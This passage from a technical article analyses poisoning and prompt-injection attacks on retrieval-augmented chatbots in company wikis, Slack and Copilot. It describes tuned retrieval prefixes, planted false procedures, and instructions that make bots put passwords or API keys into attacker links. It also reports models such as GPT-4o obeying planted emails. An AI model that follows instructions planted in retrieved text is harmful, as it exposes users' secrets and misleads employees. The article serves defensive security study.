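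The false approval address is an example of knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker plants false statements for the model to repeat or rely on. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) presented what they describe as the first such attack on RAG systems. Their attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the knowledge base. The attacker can't read the other texts or query the model. Zou and colleagues mention that an insider could add such texts to a company's private knowledge base. This would often be easier than the attack in their experiments, because an insider could read the wiki and try questions on the bot.

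Let Q be the question, R the false answer and P a planted text. The attack has two conditions:

Retrieval: P is among the top-K passages for Q

Generation: LLM(Q, P) = R

LLM(Q, P) is the model's answer when P is the only passage it receives. If P alone produces the false answer, it is more likely to do so when other passages are present. The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated the question would rank very high in the search but wouldn't contain the false answer, while a text that argued well for the false answer might not rank high enough to reach the model. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to match the question and one to make the model give the false answer.

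In a test on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a knowledge base of 2,681,468 texts, planting five texts for each target question made the model give the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions, even though the attacker had no access to the retrieval model. Five other attacks tested for comparison each succeeded on less than 70%.

The attacker's five texts for a given question make up only about one in every 536,000 texts in the knowledge base, but if they rank highest, they can fill all five places in a bot's search results. A large wiki protects against this only if it contains pages that match the question better than the attacker's do.

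A more serious doubt is whether the attacker could predict the question. Zou and colleagues chose their target questions in advance, but employees can ask about staging access in many ways. They tested rewording the question before the search as a defence and found it insufficient. The models they attacked, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old, so the 97% may not apply to current ones.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that support the correct answer. Adding that many texts takes effort and makes detection more likely. When they looked at 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset without any attack, most had fewer than three relevant texts in the top five results, so five planted texts would easily outnumber them.

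This criticism is less reassuring for a company wiki than it first appears, because a wiki is supposed to have one page for each procedure. In the staging example, only one of the legitimate passages describes the access procedure, so two false ones would outnumber it. The better the staff are at removing duplicates, the fewer correct passages an attacker has to outnumber.

Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack called CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted text per question. The text matches the question, as in PoisonedRAG, but also includes claims that the correct answer is out of date and that newer information supports the false one. In a second version, a language model rewrites these claims as a more natural passage, so that the false answer also affects related questions. The attacker must know the correct answer, but anyone with access to the bot can easily get it by asking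 first. In tests on three sets of questions, CorruptRAG had a higher success rate than four existing poisoning attacks, and Zhang and colleagues report that it got past four defences.

This fits the Copilot experiment, in which the false sales report needed both a claim that it overrode the others and an order not to cite them. CorruptRAG gets a similar result with factual claims alone, so a rule against obeying retrieved text doesn't apply to it. Giving such claims weight is also reasonable, because honest wiki editors often write that an older page is out of date.

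### Filtering by word patterns

If planted facts contain no commands, a defender might look for other signs. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noticed that PoisonedRAG's texts are unusually full of words related to the question and the false answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, retrieves more passages than the bot needs and gives each one to a small language model, which answers the question from that passage alone. It then computes

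density = (occurrences of matching words in the passage) / (different words in the passage)

A word matches if its meaning is close enough to that of a word in the question or in the small model's answer. The filter discards passages whose density of matching words reaches a chosen threshold, and the bot uses the best of those that remain.

Suppose an ordinary passage about staging has 60 different words, and matching words occur 18 times. Its density is 18/60, or 0.3. A short planted text with 25 different words and 20 occurrences of matching words has a density of 20/25, or 0.8. A filter that removes text with a density above 0.5 would remove the planted text and keep the ordinary passage. Raising the threshold would let more planted texts through, and lowering it would remove more ordinary passages.

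Because this threshold is hard to choose, Edemacu and colleagues also trained a classifier that combines the density with three other measures, including perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text). They tested their methods on knowledge bases of about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, with 100 target questions for each and five planted texts per question. They report that accuracy under attack stayed close to that of the same systems without an attack.

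The filter probably works better on these tests than it would on a wiki. An attacker who changes one email address in a genuine procedure leaves nearly every other word in place, so the density hardly changes. A legitimate FAQ page, however, often repeats the question in a heading and then answers it in a few words, which is the pattern the filter removes. A builder could check for such false positives by running the filter on the company's own pages and counting how many legitimate ones it discards.

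### When passages disagree

A bot that retrieves both the correct approval address and the false one from the wiki may detect the conflict. Even if it can't determine which address is right, it can show the employee both pages and suggest that she ask the database team.

In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how often models notice such conflicts. The researchers, who work at China Mobile, built 983 test items from 491 real queries to company systems. In 309 of the items, the retrieved passages contradicted each other. Some of these conflicts were artificial, but the researchers found them about as difficult as natural ones. The best of the 13 models, DeepSeek-R1, recognised 44.3% of the conflicts, compared with 42.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18.5% for GPT-4.1.

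An automated judge graded the answers, and on a sample it closely agreed with human experts about conflicts. All 13 models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the benchmark tested ordinary disagreements between documents, not texts that an attacker had written to make the model dismiss the correct answer. The same models might notice even fewer conflicts under attack.

Some of the test items included explicit instructions for handling conflicting sources, and all 13 models recognised significantly more conflicts in those items. Miao and colleagues did not assign these instructions at random, so other differences between the items could explain part of the gain. Even so, a sentence asking the bot to report disagreements is easy to add, and it suits a wiki better than a prompt that only tells the bot to answer from the search results. Reporting conflicts also needn't make answers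 less complete. Among the models that reason before answering, those that recognised more conflicts also tended to cover more of the relevant information.

This remedy works only if the retrieved passages include the correct page. If the attacker edits the only page that gives the approval address, the bot has no conflict to report. A filter might remove the false page, but the bot would then have to say it can't answer, and models are bad at this too. In 227 other items, the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain enough information. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, declining to answer in 42.7% of cases, while one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models declined in only 6.6%.

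### Honest pages that are out of date

Wiki pages can become wrong without anyone attacking the wiki. In March 2026, Amazon acknowledged that a recent incident on its shopping website or app involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon hasn't published the page or the advice, so it isn't clear whether the tool repeated an old instruction or drew a wrong conclusion from it.

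Amazon was responding to reports that blamed AI for a series of outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report of four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that prevented customers from checking out. The newspaper had seen an internal document that originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody later deleted the reference. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It did not identify which incident involved the wiki, so the six-hour failure may have been unrelated.

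Amazon also denies that AI caused the incident, attributing it to a user error that its systems allowed to have too broad an impact. This is a reasonable point about the size of the damage, since better safeguards might have contained the mistake wherever the advice came from. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the old page directly, but someone who opens a page can see when it last changed, which a bot's answer may not show.

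A rule against obeying retrieved text would not have prevented this, because by Amazon's account the engineer, not the AI tool, acted on the advice. A filter for planted text is not designed to remove a page written in good faith. A bot that showed the date of the page's last edit beside its advice would at least have given the engineer a reason to check, although a recent date proves little if the last editor only corrected a spelling mistake.

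## Why searching the whole wiki widens the attack surface

A stale or poisoned page can mislead a bot only if the bot searches it. The company in the staging example let its bot search the whole wiki. If it had limited the bot to ten approved pages about databases, an edit to any other page would have had no effect. Searching everything is attractive because employees also ask about payroll, laptops and parental leave, and nobody wants to pick the right pages for all those questions in advance.

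Searching the whole wiki also enlarges the bot's attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker could try to get at the system. Here, the attack surface is the set of people and channels that can put text in front of the model, which can include people who aren't allowed to use the bot.

### Counting the people who can write to the model

Suppose 12 people can edit the ten approved pages, while 3,000 can edit at least one page somewhere in the wiki. Suppose also that each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being misused, either by a dishonest owner or by a thief with the password, and that the accounts are independent of one another. For n accounts,

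P(at least one misused account) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

This comes to about 1.2% for 12 editors and about 95% for 3,000. The 0.1% rate is invented, but the gap doesn't depend much on it. At a tenth of that rate, the results would be about 0.12% and 26%.

The 95% figure is correct only if account thefts are independent. Accounts at one company share a login system, the same training and often the same phishing emails, so thefts tend to come in clusters. If most thefts fall in a few years, the chance of at least one misused account in a given year is below 95%. The expected number is still three a year, so the company would have fewer years with any misused accounts, but more misused accounts in each of those years.

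Shared causes also weaken the case for a short list of editors. If there is a separate 1% chance each year that somebody breaks into the login system and can use any account, the risk to the ten-page bot rises from 1.2% to about 2.2%. Halving the number of editors would then lower that risk by only about 0.6 percentage points.

The calculation also assigns every account the same risk. An attacker who knows how the bot works would target the 12 people who can edit its pages, so their accounts may be at more risk than the average one. But most people who steal a password probably have aims other than misleading a chatbot. The 95% is the chance that somebody hostile could plant text, which is higher than the chance that anyone does.

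If the bot searches more than the wiki, the attack surface includes more than the employees with edit rights. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives product reviews and support tickets as examples of ordinary channels an attacker can use to get a document into a knowledge base. The table shows how the set of possible authors might grow at the invented company.

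| What the bot searches | Who can put text in front of the model |
|---|---|
| Ten approved pages | 12 named editors |
| The whole wiki | 3,000 employees |
| The wiki and support tickets | Employees and any customer who can open a ticket |
| The wiki, tickets and employees' mailboxes | Anyone who has an employee's email address |

Counting accounts misses the outside text that even the 12 named editors can let in by accident. If one of them pastes a supplier's installation guide into an approved page, the model can then read text written by the supplier or by anyone who tampered with the guide.

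### What a planted passage has to outrank

Getting a passage into the wiki isn't enough. The model sees only the top-K passages, so a planted passage P can affect the answer to a question q only if no more than K − 1 other passages score higher:

number of other passages D with sim(q, D) > sim(q, P) ≤ K − 1

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Ignoring ties, the condition means P must score higher than the Kth-best of the other passages.

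Suppose K is 5 and the best legitimate passages for the staging question score 0.82, 0.79, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.63. A planted passage must score above 0.63 to reach the model. One that scores 0.75 takes third place and pushes out the passage at 0.63, while one that scores 0.60 is left out, so its contents can't affect the answer.

The condition barely hinders an attacker on the ten-page bot. If each page is a single passage, half of the knowledge base goes into every prompt, so an attacker who gains access to one of the 12 accounts can be fairly sure that the model will read what they write. Searching the whole wiki exposes the bot to far more possible attackers, but makes each one's text less likely to reach the prompt.

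As a rough test of which design is safer, suppose each misused account plants one page, and the model always sees it on the ten-page bot. The whole wiki has 250 times as many editors, so searching it is safer only if no more than about one in 250 planted pages (0.4%) ranks high enough to appear in the results.

### Tuning a passage to rank highly

Chang and colleagues studied this question because earlier work on indirect prompt injection had mostly assumed that the model would see the attacker's text. They used 11 public collections from BEIR, a standard set of tests for search systems, covering subjects such as finance, medicine and general knowledge. They took 100 questions from each collection, planted one item for each question, and checked whether that item appeared in the top five results.

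The planted item contained an instruction to give the same answer to every question. On its own, this text never reached the top five for any question in any collection. The researchers added a short prefix to bring the item's embedding closer to that of the question. A three-token prefix put the item in the top five for an average of 28.4% of questions, a five-token prefix for 63.0%, and a ten-token prefix for 94.1%. In eight of the 11 collections, the ten-token prefix worked for more than 97% of questions.

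The method is guided trial and error. A program generates many candidate prefixes, uses the embedding model to embed each one together with the planted text, and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It then generates new candidates similar to the best ones and repeats the process. The attacker has to know the question and be able to send text to the embedding model, which anyone can do with a commercial model by paying for it. They don't need to see the other documents or the model's internals. With the cheaper commercial models, a prefix cost about $0.21 per question.

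At that price, preparing for 100 different questions would cost an attacker about $21. The attacker wouldn't need a separate item for every wording of a question. When Chang and colleagues rephrased the questions, retrieval fell by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and tuning a prefix against several wordings at once restored it.

#### Competition between passages

Collection size didn't predict whether the attack would work. A ten-token prefix succeeded for 99.8% of questions on FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, and for 100% on NFCorpus, a small medical collection. The lowest rate, 74.0%, was on MS MARCO, the largest collection, with 8.8 million documents, but the next lowest was 77.5% on ArguAna, which has fewer than 100,000 documents.

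Competition from relevant documents explained the results better. Chang and colleagues measured it by the similarity score of the fifth-best legitimate document, the score a planted item must beat when K is 5. That score averaged about 0.64 on NFCorpus, where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 where it failed.

This follows from the ranking condition. Adding a page to the wiki can never lower the score a planted passage has to beat, and raises it only if the new page is closer to the question than the current Kth-best passage. Ten thousand new pages about payroll would not protect a question about the staging database, but they would give more people a reason to have edit rights.

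#### From retrieval to action

Chang and colleagues also tested what happened after a system retrieved the planted text. In a simple question-answering system, one planted item made most of the 11 models tested give the attacker's fixed answer to nearly every question. The models were all open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families, with at most 32 billion parameters.

For a more realistic test, the researchers built an email assistant on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It searched the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. They wrote prompts based on ten questions such an employee might ask, such as how to correct errors in a deal, and planted one malicious email for each question. The most damaging email was meant to make the assistant run a program that sent the attacker the user's SSH keys, which are files used to log in to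 other computers.

The attack succeeded in only 2 to 4% of trials when a single agent did all the work. In a second system, one agent coordinated several others that searched emails, handled files or ran code. There, the attack succeeded in 72% of trials with the tuned prefix alone and 80% when the email also repeated the user's question. Both systems always retrieved the tuned emails, so the ranking can't explain the difference. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code saw a request from a trusted teammate and never saw the suspicious email. They had also adapted the planted text to the second system, which may account for some of the increase.

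But when the planted email told the single agent to send a survey with a phishing link to all of the user's contacts, GPT-4o did so in more than 90% of trials. This may be because sending emails is a more ordinary part of an email assistant's work than running a strange program. A low success rate for one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence about the others, even for the same model and mailbox.

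#### What the tests left out

These rates come from old models, and newer ones may obey planted text much less often. The retrieval results should stay valid longer, because they depend on the embedding model rather than the model that writes the answer. Chang and colleagues tested eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage and Alibaba, and all were vulnerable when the attacker tuned the prefix on the same model that the search used. The comparison covered only a collection of financial questions.

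An attacker who guesses the wrong embedding model may succeed much less often. A prefix tuned on a small Qwen model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. Prefixes tuned on OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74% across the eight. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret therefore gives a company some protection, but not enough to rely on.

The experiments also used embeddings alone, without the keyword search or reranking that many company systems add. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested hybrid search on about 68,000 questions and answers about computer security. He planted documents in pairs and counted a pair as retrieved only if both documents were in the top five results. This happened in 19 of 50 attempts with embeddings alone and in none when he added keyword scores.

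This defence is weaker than it looks, because the attacks in that test had been tuned only to fool the embeddings. When Thornton tuned the documents for both kinds of search, 20 to 44% of attempts succeeded, although the sample had only 2,000 documents. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, the search always retrieved both planted documents, with or without keyword scores. Thornton still counted those attacks as failures, because the documents also turned up for innocent questions, which made them easy to notice. An attacker who wants to mislead as many employees as possible might not mind that.

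### Does a large wiki bury planted pages?

The best argument for searching the whole wiki is that the model is unlikely to see a planted page. If an attacker adds one page to a wiki of 50,000 and the model sees only five passages, the chance that one comes from that page seems small. Chang and colleagues' finding that untuned text was never retrieved appears to support this.

However, that text had nothing to do with the questions. It was a general order to ignore other information and give a fixed answer, so a search for anything specific was unlikely to find it. In an appendix, the same researchers planted false statements about each question's subject, without a tuned prefix. These reached the top five results for 46% of questions on MS MARCO, 56% on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. All three rates are more than 100 times the 0.4%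 at which searching the whole wiki would break even in the example above.

An insider has an even easier time because they can write a relevant page themselves. They know what the company calls its systems, they can see which pages the bot cites, and they can ask it questions until their own page appears. They can also edit a page that already ranks highly, as the attacker in the staging example did. Changing one sentence of a long passage usually changes its embedding very little, so the passage keeps its place in the results. The insider doesn't need to tune the text, and the size of the wiki makes no difference.

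Crude methods also work. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted documents that copied the question and added an unrelated instruction. With hybrid search, a single such document reached the top ten for every question in a collection of scientific claims and for 88.9% of questions in NFCorpus. That test used an older method in place of modern embeddings, but when the researchers planted five documents per question against a modern embedding model, at least one was retrieved almost every time.

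Copying the question had worked less well for Chang and colleagues. On ArguAna, a planted item that copied the question reached the top five results for only about 20% of the questions. Their test was harder in some ways, since it allowed one planted item and counted only the top five. ArguAna's questions are also unusually long, averaging 193 words. On the Enron emails, where the questions were short, copying the question put the planted email in the top five every time in most tasks.

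An attacker can often get a planted document retrieved without knowing the exact question. Sung and colleagues took 162 of the longer scientific claims, each with at least eight significant words, and gave the attacker only two of those words, chosen at random. At least one of five planted documents reached the top ten for 39.5% of the claims. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. An attacker who wanted to mislead people about the staging database could easily guess "staging", "database" and "access".

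*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a study by several of the same researchers, tested four simple ways of building a page around a planted instruction. Across 1,200 cases with hybrid search, the page reached the top ten 91.6% of the time. The least successful method, copying most of a relevant document and adding the instruction at the end, worked 68.0% of the time. Those copies had to compete with the originals in the search results. An insider who edits the original page avoids this competition because the edited page replaces the legitimate version.

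So burying does not protect a company from its own editors. It works better against an outsider who doesn't know the company's vocabulary or what its employees ask, and it works best on subjects that many good pages already cover. A well-kept wiki has few such subjects. A rarely discussed procedure with one short page is an easy target, and the employee asking about it is unlikely to know the right answer already.

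A model may not follow the instructions on a planted page that reaches it. Zhou and colleagues gave 104 of their planted pages to two small open models and found no confirmed case of either model carrying out the instruction. This is weak evidence of safety. The instructions mostly asked for odd tasks, such as rewriting text in a cipher, which small models may be unable to do, and the researchers settled on their definition of success after seeing some of the answers.

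Planted advice can work better than planted orders. Thornton gave five models his documents in 15 scenarios each and checked whether their answers repeated the dangerous advice in them. GPT-5.3 repeated it in 46.7% of cases and Llama 4 in 93.3%. The questions asked for things like ways to bypass a login system, so these rates may not apply to an innocent question about database access. But both models are much newer than GPT-4o, and the results suggest that a company shouldn't rely on the model to ignore dangerous advice in planted pages that the search returns.

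### One email that matched many questions

The attacks described so far each target one question. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in 2025, shows how a single message can match many questions. Only employees can use Copilot, but it searches their mailboxes, so anyone who could email them could put text in front of the model.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how an attacker's email could be retrieved for many different questions. An attacker could study the company and write an email about what employees were likely to ask, but Ravia found that such emails were rarely retrieved. An ordinary email has one embedding, so only questions close to it will find the email. Aim's researchers therefore wrote a very long email, expecting Copilot's software to split it into passages.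 Each part began with a heading that presented it as a complete guide to a common subject, such as employee onboarding or leaves of absence, and then repeated the same instructions.

Each heading gave the attacker another passage that might rank in the top K for another set of questions. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked or which embedding model it used, and they didn't need the kind of tuned prefix that Chang and colleagues later studied. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various topics, but gives no success rate.

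The email's instructions read as if they were meant for its recipient and never mentioned AI, which got them past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. They led Copilot to put the most sensitive information from its prompt into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent that information to the attacker through a Microsoft Teams address that the browser was allowed to contact. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the results.

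Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim made it public. Aim reported it in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia agrees that no customers were affected.

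The two companies' accounts are therefore consistent, though they stress different things. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise how general the problem is. Ravia claims the attack rests on design flaws found in other RAG systems, but the post demonstrates it only on Copilot. The part that depended on image addresses was specific to Microsoft's product, while the part that depended on headings would apply to any bot that splits long documents into passages and searches text from outsiders.

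An employee could use the same trick in the wiki by creating a page called "Answers to common questions" with 40 short sections. Nobody would find the format suspicious, because honest employees write such pages all the time. If the attacker added the same sentence to every section, a reader who scrolled through the page might notice the repetition, but someone who saw only the one passage quoted by the bot would not.

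### Searching more than once

The calculations above assume one search per question, but an agent can search repeatedly. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, includes repeated searching in its definition, with the model basing each new query on what it has read so far.

Every search is another chance for a planted passage to reach the model. If the chance is p for each search and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of m searches returns a planted passage is

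P(exposed) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If p is 2%, one search has a 2% chance of returning planted text, and ten searches have about an 18% chance. The 18% figure again assumes that searches are independent, which is a simplification. Ten nearly identical queries return nearly identical results, so the chance stays close to 2%. If the queries cover different subjects and at most one of them can return planted text, the chance is 20%. The chance is closer to 2% for an agent that rewords one question, and closer to 20% for one that looks up a procedure, then the team that owns it, then the tools it mentions.

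The agent that Suresh and colleagues built for company files can send five queries at a time, each returning up to ten results, so a single step can give the model up to 50 extracts. The agent averaged between four and five tool calls per question, although some of these opened or searched a document it had already found.

Repeated searching also lets one planted page lead the agent to another. Suppose the attacker's page on staging access mentions an invented approval system called "Harbor", and a second planted page describes it. An agent that reads the first page may well search for "Harbor" next. No legitimate page uses the name, so the second page has almost no competition in the search results. The attacker has in effect chosen the query and doesn't need to guess what employees will ask. None of the experiments above tested this two-step attack, but it follows directly from letting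 retrieved text shape the next query.

Repeated searching can also help the agent resist an attack, because it is more likely to find the correct procedure as well as the false one and may notice that they disagree. Agents also tend to rewrite the user's question, which can spoil an attack aimed at the original wording. Rewriting is less effective against an attacker who tunes the planted text. In one of Chang and colleagues' email tasks, the planted email that copied the user's question reached the top five results only 56% of the time, while emails with a tuned prefix always did.

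The number of searches matters most when the bot can take actions. A planted passage found in the ninth search enters the model's prompt just as one found in the first does, and by then the bot may have collected private material from several other pages. Before launch, a builder can estimate the exposure by having someone who hasn't seen the bot's search settings write a few harmless marked pages for the wiki, then counting how many of the model's prompts include them during a week of ordinary questions.

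## How editing one page can expose data the editor cannot read

So far, the attacker in the staging example has only misled employees, but they could also steal data from them. Suppose the staging database's password is on a restricted wiki page that only the 20 people on the database team can open. The attacker can't open it, but they can edit the staging access page, which everyone can read. They add an instruction telling the bot to put any password it finds into the address of a link to the attacker's server. When someone on the database team asks the bot for the staging password, the search may return both pages, and the bot may reply with a link that contains the password.

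### The confused deputy

This makes the bot a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, gave a "nearly true story" as an example. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there, including the billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

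| | Hardy's compiler | The wiki bot |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can do | Name an output file | Edit one page |
| What the attacker can't do directly | Write to the billing file | Read the restricted page |
| Whose permission the program uses | Its own | The asking employee's, or that of the bot's service account |
| Damage | Lost billing records | A password in a link |

Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory might have stopped legitimate requests. Tymshare let programs switch between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more. A wiki bot reading five passages by five authors has a similar problem.

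Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no access to the billing file wouldn't have a capability for it.

The comparison with a wiki bot is imperfect because Tymshare's customer ran the compiler, whereas an attacker who edits the wiki doesn't have to use the bot. The victim asks the bot an innocent question, perhaps months after the attacker edited the page. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* points out that a defence inspecting only the user's message can't detect such an attack.

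### Why permission checks don't stop the leak

A bot that searches with the asking user's permissions won't retrieve the restricted page when the attacker asks a question. This protection fails when the database engineer asks one, because she is allowed to read both the restricted page and the page the attacker edited.

Let R(x) be the pages that person x can read and W(x) the pages that x can edit. For a victim v and an attacker a, the theft needs a planted page p and a secret page s such that

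p ∈ W(a) ∩ R(v)

s ∈ R(v), but s ∉ R(a)

The attacker can edit a page p that the victim can read, and the victim can read a secret page s that the attacker can't. The permission check only establishes that both pages are in R(v). To catch the problem, the software would also have to check whether everyone who can edit p can read s, which isn't true in the staging example.

A service account increases the risk if it can read the restricted page and the developers add no filter of their own, because the attacker can then ask the bot for the password. Even if the system prompt forbids revealing confidential pages, the attacker can plant an instruction in the wiki to reveal them, then ask the question and read the reply without needing a victim to ask anything or click on a link. If the attacker waits for someone else to ask, a question from any of the company's 3,000 employees could trigger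 the leak, not just one from the 20 people on the database team. Uber reduces this risk by indexing only sources that most engineers could already read, which leaves fewer secrets for the account to expose.

Permissions can also change after the software has copied a page. RoyChowdhury and colleagues warn about an owner who accidentally shares a confidential file and withdraws access before the recipient opens it. In an ordinary file system, nothing would leak, but Copilot might still answer from its stored copy. In the researchers' tests, deleted text disappeared from Copilot's answers within minutes, so this is a smaller problem than a planted page, which can stay in a wiki for years.

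### The Slack AI case

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this kind of theft in Slack. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on Slack AI, a feature that answers employees' questions using their company's Slack messages:

1. An employee stores an API key, a secret string that programs use to access a service, in a private channel with no other members.
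2. The attacker creates a public channel, also with no other members, and posts a message there. The message tells the model to respond to requests for the key with a fake error and a link whose address contains the key.
3. The employee asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI searches the employee's private channels and all public channels, including ones the employee hasn't joined, so both messages enter the prompt.
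4. Slack AI displays the fake error and invites the employee to click on the link to log in again.
5. The employee clicks. The browser sends the key to the attacker's server as part of the address, and the attacker reads it in the server's log.

The attacker never had access to the private channel and didn't know the key. The theft required an employee to click a link, and the employee could have seen by hovering over it that it led to an unfamiliar website. But logging in again is a normal response to an error, and the message came from a tool the employee had reason to trust.

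The reply also cited only the employee's own message, although the attacker's message had clearly shaped it. In the Copilot experiment described earlier, the dishonest saleswoman had to request that her report not be cited, but the attacker's message here made no such request. It was also missing from the first page of search results, so an employee who looked into the strange error would probably not have found it. In a second demonstration, where the attacker planted a phishing link in answers about a manager's messages, the citation did lead to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were somewhat random. Citations can therefore help an employee find a planted message, but they may also omit a message that shaped the answer.

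PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on August 14. On August 19, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in the video came from a public channel, and that letting all members of a workspace search public channels was "intended behavior". That explains why the employee's search could find the attacker's message, but not why a key from a private channel ended up in a link to an outside server. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (2024), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", took the reply as a sign that Slack didn't yet understand the problem.

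PromptArmor published its report on August 20, and Slack released a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) said somebody with an account in the same workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". Slack also said it had no evidence at that time of unauthorised access to customer data. It didn't explain in the statement what the patch changed.

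Slack was right that the attack had several requirements: the attacker needed an account, and the employee had to ask a question that retrieved both messages and then click a link. PromptArmor, which sells AI security products, gave no success rate, and its planted message named the service that the key belonged to. PromptArmor inferred that an attacker might not need to know the service, because the same search also brought up other messages about API keys.

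An attacker may also not have needed an account, despite what Slack's statement implied. On August 14, Slack AI began searching uploaded files as well as messages. PromptArmor expected that an outsider could hide an instruction in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it, but it had tested Slack AI before the change and hadn't tried this.

### A similar attack in Confluence

*RAG Poisoning in enterprise knowledge sources* (Gojsalić, 2024) describes the same kind of attack on an assistant connected to Confluence. Alice runs a Confluence space and can read its locked pages, some of which contain API keys. Bob can open only one page in that space. He adds an instruction to that page to create a picture of a cat with the API key in its file name. He also adds words such as "endpoint" and "region", guessing that they appear on the locked pages. When Alice asks about the company's infrastructure,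 the assistant retrieves Bob's page together with the locked ones.

Gojsalić's company, SplxAI, sells a tool that tests AI systems by attacking them, and the post reports that the tool succeeded in this scenario. The post doesn't show how often the attack works or that anyone has used it against a real company. It is also vague about how the data reaches Bob. Gojsalić says the data leaks to him once Alice clicks on a link or opens the result, but Bob can't see a file name in Alice's private chat. The picture's address would have to point to a server he controls, or the reply would have to appear somewhere he can read it.

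If Alice asks her question in a Slack channel that Bob has joined, and the bot searches with her permissions and replies there, Bob can read anything it quotes from her locked pages. This could happen without a planted instruction, though an instruction to include all relevant keys would make it more likely. A builder can prevent it by having the bot reply privately whenever it uses a restricted page, or by limiting each search to pages that everyone in the channel can read.

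### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can steal data when a system combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out

GPT-4o rarely sent out the user's login files in Chang and colleagues' single-agent test, so Willison's statement that an attacker can "easily" trick such a system is too strong as a general claim. The list is still useful because removing any one of the three should stop the theft, however readily the model obeys, and the Slack case provides a test of this.

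If Slack AI had searched only public channels, the model would never have received the key, so it couldn't have leaked it. However, many employees want help finding things in their private messages. Limiting the search also wouldn't have stopped the phishing demonstration, because a fake login link can steal a password that was never in Slack.

Removing untrusted content would have been harder. If Slack AI had searched only channels the employee had joined, it wouldn't have found the attacker's message, which was in a channel with no other members. But the attacker could have posted it in a busy channel the employee had joined, where colleagues would have been more likely to notice it. Removing all untrusted content would have meant excluding everything a dishonest colleague could write, which is most of the content in Slack.

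The easiest fix seems to be blocking the route by which data leaves the workspace. If Slack AI had displayed links only to pages inside the workspace, the key would have appeared only on the employee's screen. The attacker could still have tried to persuade the employee to copy the key into an outside website, but that is a much less natural request than clicking a link. Willison reports that vendors usually fix these flaws by closing the route that the data took. Slack may have done the same, but it didn't say in its statement whether it had.

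### Previews and images that need no click

Blocking every route by which data could leak is hard, because software often opens web addresses without anybody clicking on them. When a Slack message contains a link, Slack can fetch the page to show its title and a picture, which is called unfurling. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, explains how this could leak data. If a planted instruction makes a bot post a link to the attacker's server with a secret in the address, Slack sends the secret to that server when it requests the preview.

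Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* demonstrated this in 2025 with a connector from Anthropic that lets AI agents post in Slack. A company could configure the connector to let the agent post only in a single private channel, which the attacker couldn't read. In the test, an instruction hidden in a document still made the agent copy a message from another channel into a link's address, and Slack's preview software sent the message out. The US government's vulnerability database also lists the flaw (NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail*).

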